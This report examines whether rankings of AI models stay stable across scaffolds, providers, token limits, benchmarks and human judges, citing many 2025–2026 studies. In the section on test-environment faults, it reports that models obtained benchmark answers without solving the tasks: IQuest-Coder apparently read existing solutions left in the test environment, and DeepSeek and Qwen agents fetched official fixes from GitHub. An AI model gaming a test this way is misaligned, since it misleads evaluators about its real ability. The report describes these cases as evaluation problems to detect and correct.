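Only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash moved relative to the others. It came second under OpenCode, tied for second under Claude Code and came fourth under mini-SWE-agent. Between OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, two of the 21 pairs of models changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.81. Some of this movement is probably noise, because swapping scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Swapping models changed 26%.

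Liu and Han ran four of the models on the remaining, mostly easier tasks. The models kept the same order under all three scaffolds, even though Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower under OpenCode than under the other two. The likely cause of the lower score is the limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at the limit failed. Such a limit most lowers the scores of models that write long replies, so it can reorder models whose scores are closer.

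*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models under seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol came first under six of the seven, and Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B took the last two places under six. The seven models in between had almost no consistent order. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, was eighth under OpenAI's Codex and first under Nanobot. Kendall's W, calculated from the published scores, is 0.69 for all ten models but only 0.17 for those seven, whose average scores across all the scaffolds are within 2 points of one another. The study ran each combination only once, so chance could account for many of the changes in rank.

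A change of scaffold can also change which model ranks first. On *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding in existing repositories, GPT-5.3-Codex led under the OpenCode scaffold and GPT-5.4 led under Cline, though the gap between them shifted by only 2.1 points. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 27.7 points lower under Cline than under OpenCode.

### Larger reversals and stable orders

Some reversals occur between models that are far apart under one of the scaffolds. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models under four scaffolds, with four attempts at every task. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, MiniMax M3 led DeepSeek V4 Flash by 31 points under OpenCode but trailed it by 6 under Codex. Three of the six model pairs changed order between those two scaffolds, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings was zero.

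Poor connections between the programs probably caused some of these reversals. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a run ended normally with a result that the harness could grade. On the SWE-bench tasks, Kimi K2.7's runs under Codex did so about 18 percentage points less often than the averages for the model and the scaffold would predict. Liu and Han cite a similar problem in another comparison, where one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

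Scores from completed runs can differ just as much. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days, Kimi came first of three models under OpenCode, with 70.4 points, and last under Codex, with 12.0, even though all its Codex runs ended normally.

Other studies found no reordering. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on AI research and development, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code kept the same order under Claude Code, their makers' scaffolds and OpenCode. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, seven of the nine models varied by at most 2.3 points across scaffolds, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points.

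In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model with both a common scaffold and its own maker's scaffold. They estimated that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds. This supports their conclusion that the model matters more than the scaffold, but it is weaker evidence about how the models rank. A scaffold that helps one model and hurts another by the same amount has no average effect, but it can still reverse their order.

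The type of task matters as well. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 attempts. On Online Mind2Web, a test of website use, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI models with one called SeeAct. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, later analysed a larger set of results from the same leaderboard. They estimated the generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects stable differences. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold, it was between 0.94 and 0.99. For the models themselves, it ranged from 0.84 to 0.15 depending on the benchmark, and was lowest on Online Mind2Web. Adding any number of similar tasks to that benchmark would barely raise it. Most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds,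 so the estimates for models are very uncertain.

### Providers and sampling settings

Different companies often host the same open-weight model. Epoch AI ran several such models on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond through many providers, averaging four runs for each. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% through Together and Fireworks and below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's news report on the analysis, *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A model that scored 60% would therefore rank above or below GLM-4.6 depending on the provider.

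Much of the difference came from failed requests. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty or unfinished replies, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct effort setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so all three effort levels scored the same. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. It normally resolves such errors before reporting a score on its public benchmarking site, so the 40-point range is wider than a careful evaluator would publish.

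These measurements are about a year old, and providers do fix bugs. But Epoch AI found that providers served new models noticeably worse than established ones, so the same problem may recur with each new release, which is when readers are most interested in a ranking. Kapoor and colleagues add that some providers replace a model's weights without notice, so rerunning a test with the same model name may test a different model.

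Sampling settings seem to matter much less. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, the score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant.

### Token limits, effort and attempts

A tight token limit favours models that answer briefly. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four open-weight models between 64 and 4,096 tokens per question. The leader changed on all three of their benchmarks. These are the top two on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark:

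| Token limit | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% |
| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 76.6% |
| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% |

The researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of tokens before giving it. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS led overall at 4,096 tokens, but Qwen led on the problems that all four models had finished. The overall ranking applies to a user who has the same token limit. The ranking on finished problems applies to one who can let the models finish, although those problems are probably easier than the rest. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest model led at 512 tokens with 21.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the benchmark's four options, so that ranking is little evidence of scientific knowledge.

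Few evaluators would now use limits this low. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond. But higher limits can still cut models off, as OpenCode's did, and a slow computer can also cause this. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing setup alone can move scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the developers followed Anthropic's method and ran the tasks with generous resources before setting limits on time, processors and memory.

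More reasoning helps some models more than others. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting scored no better in 21 of them. The effect can also depend on the scaffold. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell 11 points under mini-SWE-agent but rose 2 to 3 points under the other two scaffolds. Neither study reports how the order of models changed. Hardy and colleagues avoid ambiguity about effort by treating each setting as a separate model.

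Scoring the same runs by a different number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On the 45 SWE-bench tasks under Codex, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved an average of 36.1% per attempt and MiniMax M3 solved 30.6%. If a task counts as solved when any of the four attempts succeeded, MiniMax leads by 55.6% to 46.7%. MiniMax gained more from extra attempts because it was less consistent. The second ranking suits users who can check each patch and discard the failures, but the average is more relevant to users who will accept the first patch.

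### Faults in the test environment

A task that no agent can solve does not affect the ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the rankings before and after the repairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.96.

Faults that only some models exploit are more dangerous to rankings. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench. The test environment had apparently included the project's later history, and the model read the existing solutions there. Web access can also let models find existing solutions. In early runs by Liu and Han, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off access.

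Omitting tasks can also distort a comparison. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. A model that scored 70% on those 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, a range that can cover many places on a crowded leaderboard.

### A common setup or each model's best?

Evaluators disagree about which scaffold to use because the choice can change the ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. The standard scaffold therefore understates what a Claude Code user would get, but the score with Claude Code reflects its engineers' work as well as the model's ability.

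Testing every model in the same scaffold shows which does best in that scaffold. This is the natural choice for a company that has already built its software and needs to choose a model for it. However, the scaffold may suit one model and handicap another. In *Harness-Bench*, Kimi-K3 ranked ninth of ten when every model ran under Claude Code, but it ties for fifth if each model is credited with its best score from the seven scaffolds.

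Testing each model in its best setup instead measures what the model can achieve with good engineering around it. That is useful to someone buying a finished product or assessing how capable the strongest systems are. But one developer may have spent far more effort on its setup than another, and Epoch AI warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. Picking the highest of several scores also rewards luck. The developer's own scaffold may not be the best one for its model. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better under Claude Code than under the other two scaffolds.

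Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with one shared scaffold, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, though it raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. A well-chosen shared scaffold therefore seems to make little difference to average scores, even if it is unfair to a particular model.

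Hardy and colleagues recommend testing the same models under several scaffolds when the aim is to rank the models themselves. This costs more, but the result depends less on any one scaffold. Results are hardest to interpret on leaderboards that mix setups, with one model run in its maker's product and another in a generic scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that scaffold effects differed between models on general-assistant tasks, and it calls such a pairing close to uninterpretable as a comparison of models. A buyer can still use the pairing to see which of the two complete systems scored higher.

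## Do rankings carry over to new questions and other benchmarks?

The image classifiers of the 2010s mostly kept their rankings when tested on new images, even when those images had little in common with the old ones. Rankings of language models agree much less from one benchmark to the next, most likely because some models have been trained more than others for a particular kind of test.

### ImageNet with new photographs

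Throughout the 2010s, researchers ranked image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier has to choose the right label for each photograph from 1,000 possibilities. Researchers tested on the same public images for years, so many suspected that the best models had fitted those images without getting better at recognising objects in general.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by repeating the procedure that had produced the original test set. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels under the same instructions. They then ran more than 60 models on 10,000 of the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order hardly changed, as these seven models illustrate:

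| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line predicts the new scores well:

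*new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2*

Two models that originally scored 80% and 75% would score about 68.6% and 63.1% on the new images, so the better one slightly extends its lead. This is evidence against the suspicion that the best scores came from tuning models to the old images. If they had, the best models should have lost the most on the new images, but they lost slightly less than the others. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, the models almost regained their original scores.

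The top-ranked model did change, though. The new leader had been fourth, 0.4 points behind the previous leader, and on the new images the two models' scores are the same to one decimal place. A rebuilt test can confirm the order of models that are several points apart without showing which of the top few is best.

John Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in language tasks. He built a new test set for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, and found no sign that models had overfitted to the old one. He also built three more test sets using text from outside Wikipedia. Scores on these fell sharply, but a model's original score still predicted its new one closely. Miller then compared more than 100,000 models across 60 changes of data, mostly in image recognition, and the straight-line relationship between original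 and new scores held in most cases.

### ImageNot

All of the classifiers Recht tested were trained on ImageNet's training images, and the new test used the same 1,000 labels, so the results left open whether some designs ranked higher because they suit ImageNet in particular. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) replaced the training images and the labels too.

ImageNot matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 labels and 1,000 images for each, but differs in almost everything else. Salaudeen and Hardt excluded every label that overlapped with ImageNet's. Software chose the images from a huge web collection by comparing each caption with the dictionary definition of the label, and nobody checked them by hand. As a result, many images have the wrong label. The researchers then trained nine network designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet (2012) to much more recent ones, giving each the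 same budget for adjusting its settings.

Accuracy was roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order. Each design's improvement over the earlier ones was also about the same on both datasets.

The nine models were far apart to begin with, because Salaudeen and Hardt chose ones that each marked a notable change in design. The result is therefore weaker evidence about models that are nearly tied. They also discuss an older study by Kornblith and colleagues, who trained models on several smaller datasets and found that the ranking did not fully carry over, although ImageNet accuracy still predicted the other scores well.

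### Hardt's thesis

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, who co-authored *ImageNot*, concludes from this work that accuracy figures do not replicate from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but that rankings replicate surprisingly well. He therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks and the scores much less important.

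ImageNet rankings also change little under different scoring rules. The original competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses, a lenient rule for photographs that often show several objects. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a review of what conclusions benchmark results can support, reports that the ranking stays largely the same when models get only one guess, or when an image can have several correct labels. Finer comparisons, such as the size of the gap between two models, are more sensitive to the rule.

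The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often human graders found an AI agent's work on freelance jobs at least as good as a paid professional's. The rate was 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An AI judge that the researchers tried put the models in the same order, but it gave Opus about two and a half times the human graders' score and GPT-5.5 almost three times, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Three models have only six possible orders, so this is a weak test of whether rankings carry over.

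Hardt does not extend the thesis to language models as they are usually tested, for two reasons. Their leaderboards often combine many tasks into a single ranking, so the order of the top models can depend on which weaker models are included. Also, nobody outside the company that built a model knows what it was trained on.

### Practice at the test and leaked answers

ImageNet supplied training images along with the test, so models that competed on it had similar preparation. A language model instead arrives with whatever its developer chose to train it on. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed and a stronger one has not. (Coaching raises the same difficulty in exams for pupils.)

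Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this problem training on the test task, which means including data relevant to a benchmark's task in a model's training. Suppose a developer adds 100,000 multiple-choice questions from old textbooks to the training data. If none of them appears in MMLU, the developer has not cheated, and the model may have become more useful. But the model has practised answering multiple-choice questions, and a rival that knows just as much may score lower on MMLU without that practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that such differences in training could explain why one family of models appears better than another.

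A leak occurs when the benchmark's own questions end up in the training data, so that the model can recall the answers. A model that relied on recall loses its advantage on new questions of the same kind. By contrast, practice at the task still helps on those questions, and its benefit shrinks only when the task changes.

GSM1k, from 2024, is the best-known check for leaks. It consists of new school mathematics problems written to match those in GSM8K, an older benchmark whose questions had long been public. Accuracy fell by up to eight points, as Bommarito (2026) notes in *SHELF*. A loss of that size can reorder models if others lose less, but, as with the ImageNet result, a general fall may only mean that the new questions are harder. The models tested are also long out of date. Even if every model had kept its score, GSM1k could not have shown whether some had been trained on more school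 mathematics, because that training would help on both tests.

### Giving every model the same preparation

If unequal practice makes rankings disagree, giving every model the same practice should make them agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 open-weight models from six families, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and others had been trained further to follow instructions.

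The researchers used 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each, covering language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. They first scored every model as released. Then, for each benchmark, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of every model, meaning that they trained it a little further on that benchmark's training examples. Each copy went through the examples five times at each of three learning rates (a setting for how strongly each example changes the model). They kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions and scored it on the test questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models and two rankings for every benchmark, one before fine-tuning and one after.

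The table shows how well the rankings on different benchmarks agreed, as average Kendall's tau.

| Benchmarks compared | Models as released | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with each of the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The nine language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| The five question-answering benchmarks | 0.61 | 0.83 |
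| GSM8K with MathQA (both mathematics) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| CommonsenseQA with Social-IQA (both common sense) | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Sixty-one models form 1,830 pairs. At a tau of 0.52, two benchmarks typically rank roughly 440 of those pairs in opposite orders. After the training, that number falls to about 220. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and both exceptions involve Social-IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations.

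Among released models, the rankings from two mathematics benchmarks agree only slightly more than those from any two benchmarks on average, with a tau of 0.55 compared with 0.52. This is a reason for caution when using these benchmarks to choose a model for mathematics.

### What the training equalised

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that fine-tuning did not create the agreement itself by making the models more alike. They measured how well each model, before any fine-tuning, predicted text from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and scientific abstracts, all published after the models' release. For base models, the ranking on this measure closely matched the benchmark ranking after fine-tuning (average tau 0.78), so the ability that fine-tuning revealed was largely present beforehand. The match was much weaker for models with instruction training (0.51). Zhang and colleagues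 expected this, because instruction training tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

The training may have equalised how well the models suited the scoring method, as well as how much they had practised the task. The researchers scored 22 of the 24 benchmarks by comparing the likelihoods of the answer options, which can penalise a model for its habits of phrasing or its preference for certain letters. Training on examples in the same form would reduce that penalty even if the model learned nothing else. Solved examples in a prompt made rankings steadier in *Brittlebench*, perhaps partly for the same reason.

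Rankings also agree more easily when models differ greatly in size, and here the largest has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. After the training, a single underlying factor accounts for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rises with the amount of computation used to train the model. Much of the restored order therefore consists of large models ranking above small ones, which is unsurprising. This doesn't show that the training would settle the order of two leading models of similar size.

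Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly small ones, failed to improve with training. Rankings on those benchmarks would probably have agreed less, so the 0.76 may be somewhat too high. The researchers also left out one benchmark whose ranking of the released models conflicted with nearly all the others, which makes the 0.52 too high as well.

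Bommarito's newer benchmark, SHELF, tests embedding models, a different kind of model that turns a text into a list of numbers for other software to use. Its tasks come from library cataloguing. To sort documents by subject, Bommarito fitted the same simple classifier on top of every model, using the same labelled documents, so every model had the same preparation for the task. The models' ranking on SHELF's AI-written documents had a correlation of 0.87 with their ranking on passages from real books and 0.77 with their ranking on university catalogue records, although their scores did not carry over.

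This fits the idea that equal preparation stabilises rankings, although SHELF has no comparison without equal preparation. Its results also suggest caution about small samples of models. The rankings for sorting by subject and sorting by genre had a correlation of only 0.45 across the first nine models that Bommarito ran, all of them small, but 0.82 once every model had finished.

### Preparation without training data

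Train-before-test needs suitable training examples, and many benchmarks have none. The AIME mathematics competition, for instance, has no official training set. MMLU comes with extra questions, but they mostly test reading comprehension instead of general knowledge. The choice of examples also affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

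Their alternative relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it what form an answer should take.
2. The model attempts each benchmark question many times without seeing the answer key. Its most common answer counts as correct, and attempts that gave this answer earn the reward. If 11 of 16 attempts at a problem end in 18, for example, the training rewards those 11.

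Neither stage works well alone, because a model that doesn't understand the task produces no meaningful majority to learn from, and a model trained only on the single question overfits to it.

Wang and Heckel compared model rankings on three mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K and MathQA ranked the released models very differently, but much more similarly after training on the test questions. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it agreed both before and after training. To check for overfitting, the researchers also trained models on half of another benchmark and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models had not just become fitted to particular questions. Using different starting questions changed the score by less than a point.

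Several research groups have released versions of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training in mathematical reasoning. In the published results, these versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel's training, the gap almost vanished and the base model overtook several of them, though a version trained on the output of DeepSeek's much stronger R1 model stayed ahead.

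With majority voting, training rewards a wrong answer if it is the model's most common answer to a question. The method should help most on questions that a model already answers correctly more often than it gives any single wrong answer, and the share of such questions differs between models. The evidence on rankings is also limited to mathematics, where it is easy to tell whether two answers match. It is not yet known whether the same approach would align rankings of legal or medical writing.

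### Potential and performance as released

Most people use a language model as its developer released it, so they have good reason to prefer a model that has practised their task over one that has not. A customer who needs mathematics problems solved now gains nothing from learning that the base Qwen model could have caught up with more training. On this view, few users need to know how models compare after further training, which is what train-before-test measures.

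Zhang and colleagues accept part of this. They describe their rankings as measures of potential, meant to accompany tests of released models, not replace them. They argue that potential matters because benchmarks meant to test the same skill rank released models differently, no benchmark matches a real application exactly, and companies often adapt models before using them.

The last reason is convincing for a company that plans to fine-tune an open-weight model on its own documents. The company needs the model that will be best after training, which may not be the one that ranks highest as released. The other two are good reasons to distrust someone else's leaderboard, but they don't show that a user should choose a model by its potential instead. If two mathematics benchmarks rank models differently because the models were trained on different kinds of problems, each ranking may be correct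 for its own kind. A user with a third kind of problem would learn more from trying the released models on some examples of it.

Train-before-test is also hard to apply to the leading commercial models, because some providers do not easily allow fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers for this, but evaluators still have to compare those models as they are.

### The leading models on practical work

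The strongest commercial models rank in a different order on different benchmarks. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compared the two leading models of September 2026 on nine benchmarks chosen for their comparable test conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on five and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on four. For example, Astra was 12 points ahead on a test of scientific computing, and Fable was almost 8 points ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

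An index that averages several benchmarks hides such differences, and its ranking depends on which benchmarks it includes. The testing company Artificial Analysis updated its index twice within about a week that month. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 before the changes. It led by 57 to 55 after the company added new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, which the best models had nearly solved. The two models tied at 53 after the company added tests of command-line work and office automation.

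Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and compared the results with the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. None met it, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

A ranking only compares models with one another, so the top model can still be inadequate for a particular job. An organisation with similar work could learn whether a model is good enough from Epoch AI's test, but not from the index.

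Two other tests of practical work favour Astra. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The comparison was slightly uneven because Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on their benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, but judged Astra poor at software engineering.

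Even when two tests rank the same model first, that model may not be the best choice for every user. Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect the most capable models to have the greatest effect, and left out government and real estate. A software company would learn more from their software engineering tasks than from their overall ranking, and a city administration would need tasks drawn from its own work.

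## Do rankings depend on which people judge and which models are compared?

Judges of different ages rank the same AI models noticeably differently, and judges who write in different languages probably do too. The choice of models to compare can also change the rankings, even without human votes, because several common scoring methods rate each model against the others in the test. In both cases, models with similar scores change rank the most.

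### From votes to ratings

Arena's voters have four choices for each pair of anonymous answers: the left one is better, the right one is better, a tie, or both are bad. They learn the models' names only after voting, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, explain. To combine many such votes into one ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every AI model a rating *R* and predicts each result from the difference between two ratings:

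*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))*

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it 91%. Arena's software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each model. The votes determine only the differences between ratings, so Arena fixed one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and placed the others relative to it.

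A surprising vote moves the ratings more than an expected one. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its rating nine times as much as a win raises it.

Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers. The public voting records distinguish them only by a code derived from their network address and don't include their age or occupation. Voters also write the questions, so a different group would ask different questions as well as have different preferences.

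### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings.

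Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The second-place version had lost to two much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing those losses moved it to first.

The table compares these chosen removals with random ones. For the last column, the researchers deleted 1% of the votes at random and repeated this 100 times.

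| Data | Votes or games | Chosen removals that changed the leader | Random trials in which the leader stayed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 77 of 100 |
| Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 100 of 100 |
| Arena for questions about images | 29,845 | 28 | 100 of 100 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 100 of 100 |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 | 100 of 100 |

The researchers found the two votes by deliberately searching for the most damaging ones, so the result doesn't show how often chance would change the winner. When they deleted about 575 of the human votes at random, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials.

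The two GPT-4 versions were practically tied. Deleting a random 1% of the votes changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials, though a deletion that small typically shifts a rating gap by only about a tenth of its standard error. The lead must therefore have been less than a tenth of a standard error, so a fresh set of votes from the same kind of people would have put either version first almost equally often.

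MT-bench's ranking was much sturdier, since 92 votes, or 2.7% of the total, had to be removed before Claude-v1 replaced GPT-4 at the top. Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from MT-bench's 80 carefully designed questions and its expert judges, most of whom were graduate students. The benchmark also had only six models, which makes a near-tie for first place less likely. Basketball scores don't depend on judges' preferences, yet 17 games out of nearly 110,000 decided which team came first, which suggests that the gaps between competitors matter at least as much as the judges.

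Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which a model ranks below only those whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can tie for first place. Removing 29 specifically chosen votes still changed which models tied for first.

Careless voting can also change rankings. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao, Rush and Goyal in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

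### Stricter voters, same order

Voters' standards can rise while the models stay the same. Chen and colleagues examined 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same individuals became harsher over time, so new voters cannot explain the whole change.

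The order of the models barely changed. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model of each pair about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the beginning. The estimated trend was 0.00 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. Some pairs could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out in this average, but weaker models did not generally catch up.

The stricter standard therefore worked mostly like a harder test. Votes on which of two answers is better are safer to combine across several years than judgments of whether an answer is good enough.

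### Judges of different ages

Some researchers recruit judges from chosen groups instead of relying on volunteers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a leaderboard based on the judgments of 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain. They came from 22 groups that differed in country, age, ethnicity and politics. All three authors work at Prolific, the company that supplied the participants.

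Each judge chose a topic and discussed it with two anonymous models at once, sending both the same messages. Judges had to send at least three messages before voting. The researchers used a version of the Bradley-Terry model to rank 28 models, first for the two countries' populations as a whole and then for each group.

Rankings varied most with the judges' age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second among the youngest judges and tenth among the oldest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and did better among older judges than younger ones.

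Some of these shifts are probably noise. Many models below the top few had ratings too close to tell apart, so a small difference in votes could move them several places. But noise should affect the political and ethnic groups at least as much as the age groups, because most of the political and ethnic groups are smaller. So the larger effect of age is probably real, at least for the 2025 models the judges saw.

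The ranking also depended on which quality the judges compared. Grok 3 came second when they compared how well the models reasoned and completed the task, but eighth when they compared communication style. A company that wants a friendly assistant for mostly older customers could reasonably choose a different model from a company that wants a good analyst for a young team.

### Languages and cultures

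Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, sorted about 89,000 Arena votes by conversation language and ranked 52 models separately for individual languages and language families. The five models ranked highest overall each moved by an average of 5 to 14 places across the families. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

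Small samples probably exaggerate these differences. Moondra and colleagues calculated a ranking for any group with at least 50 votes. Since each vote involves two models, 50 votes give each of the 52 models only about two appearances on average, and one unlucky loss can send a model to the bottom. They also tested how well each group's ranking predicted the votes used to calculate it. That favours small groups, because ratings can fit a handful of votes almost perfectly even when they predict new votes poorly.

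Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) split Arena's votes into only four language groups in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, which should leave more votes in each group. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on average but did markedly worse in some of the groups. To protect the worst-served group, their method would divide requests among four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This is better evidence that no single model suits everybody than the smallest language rankings are.

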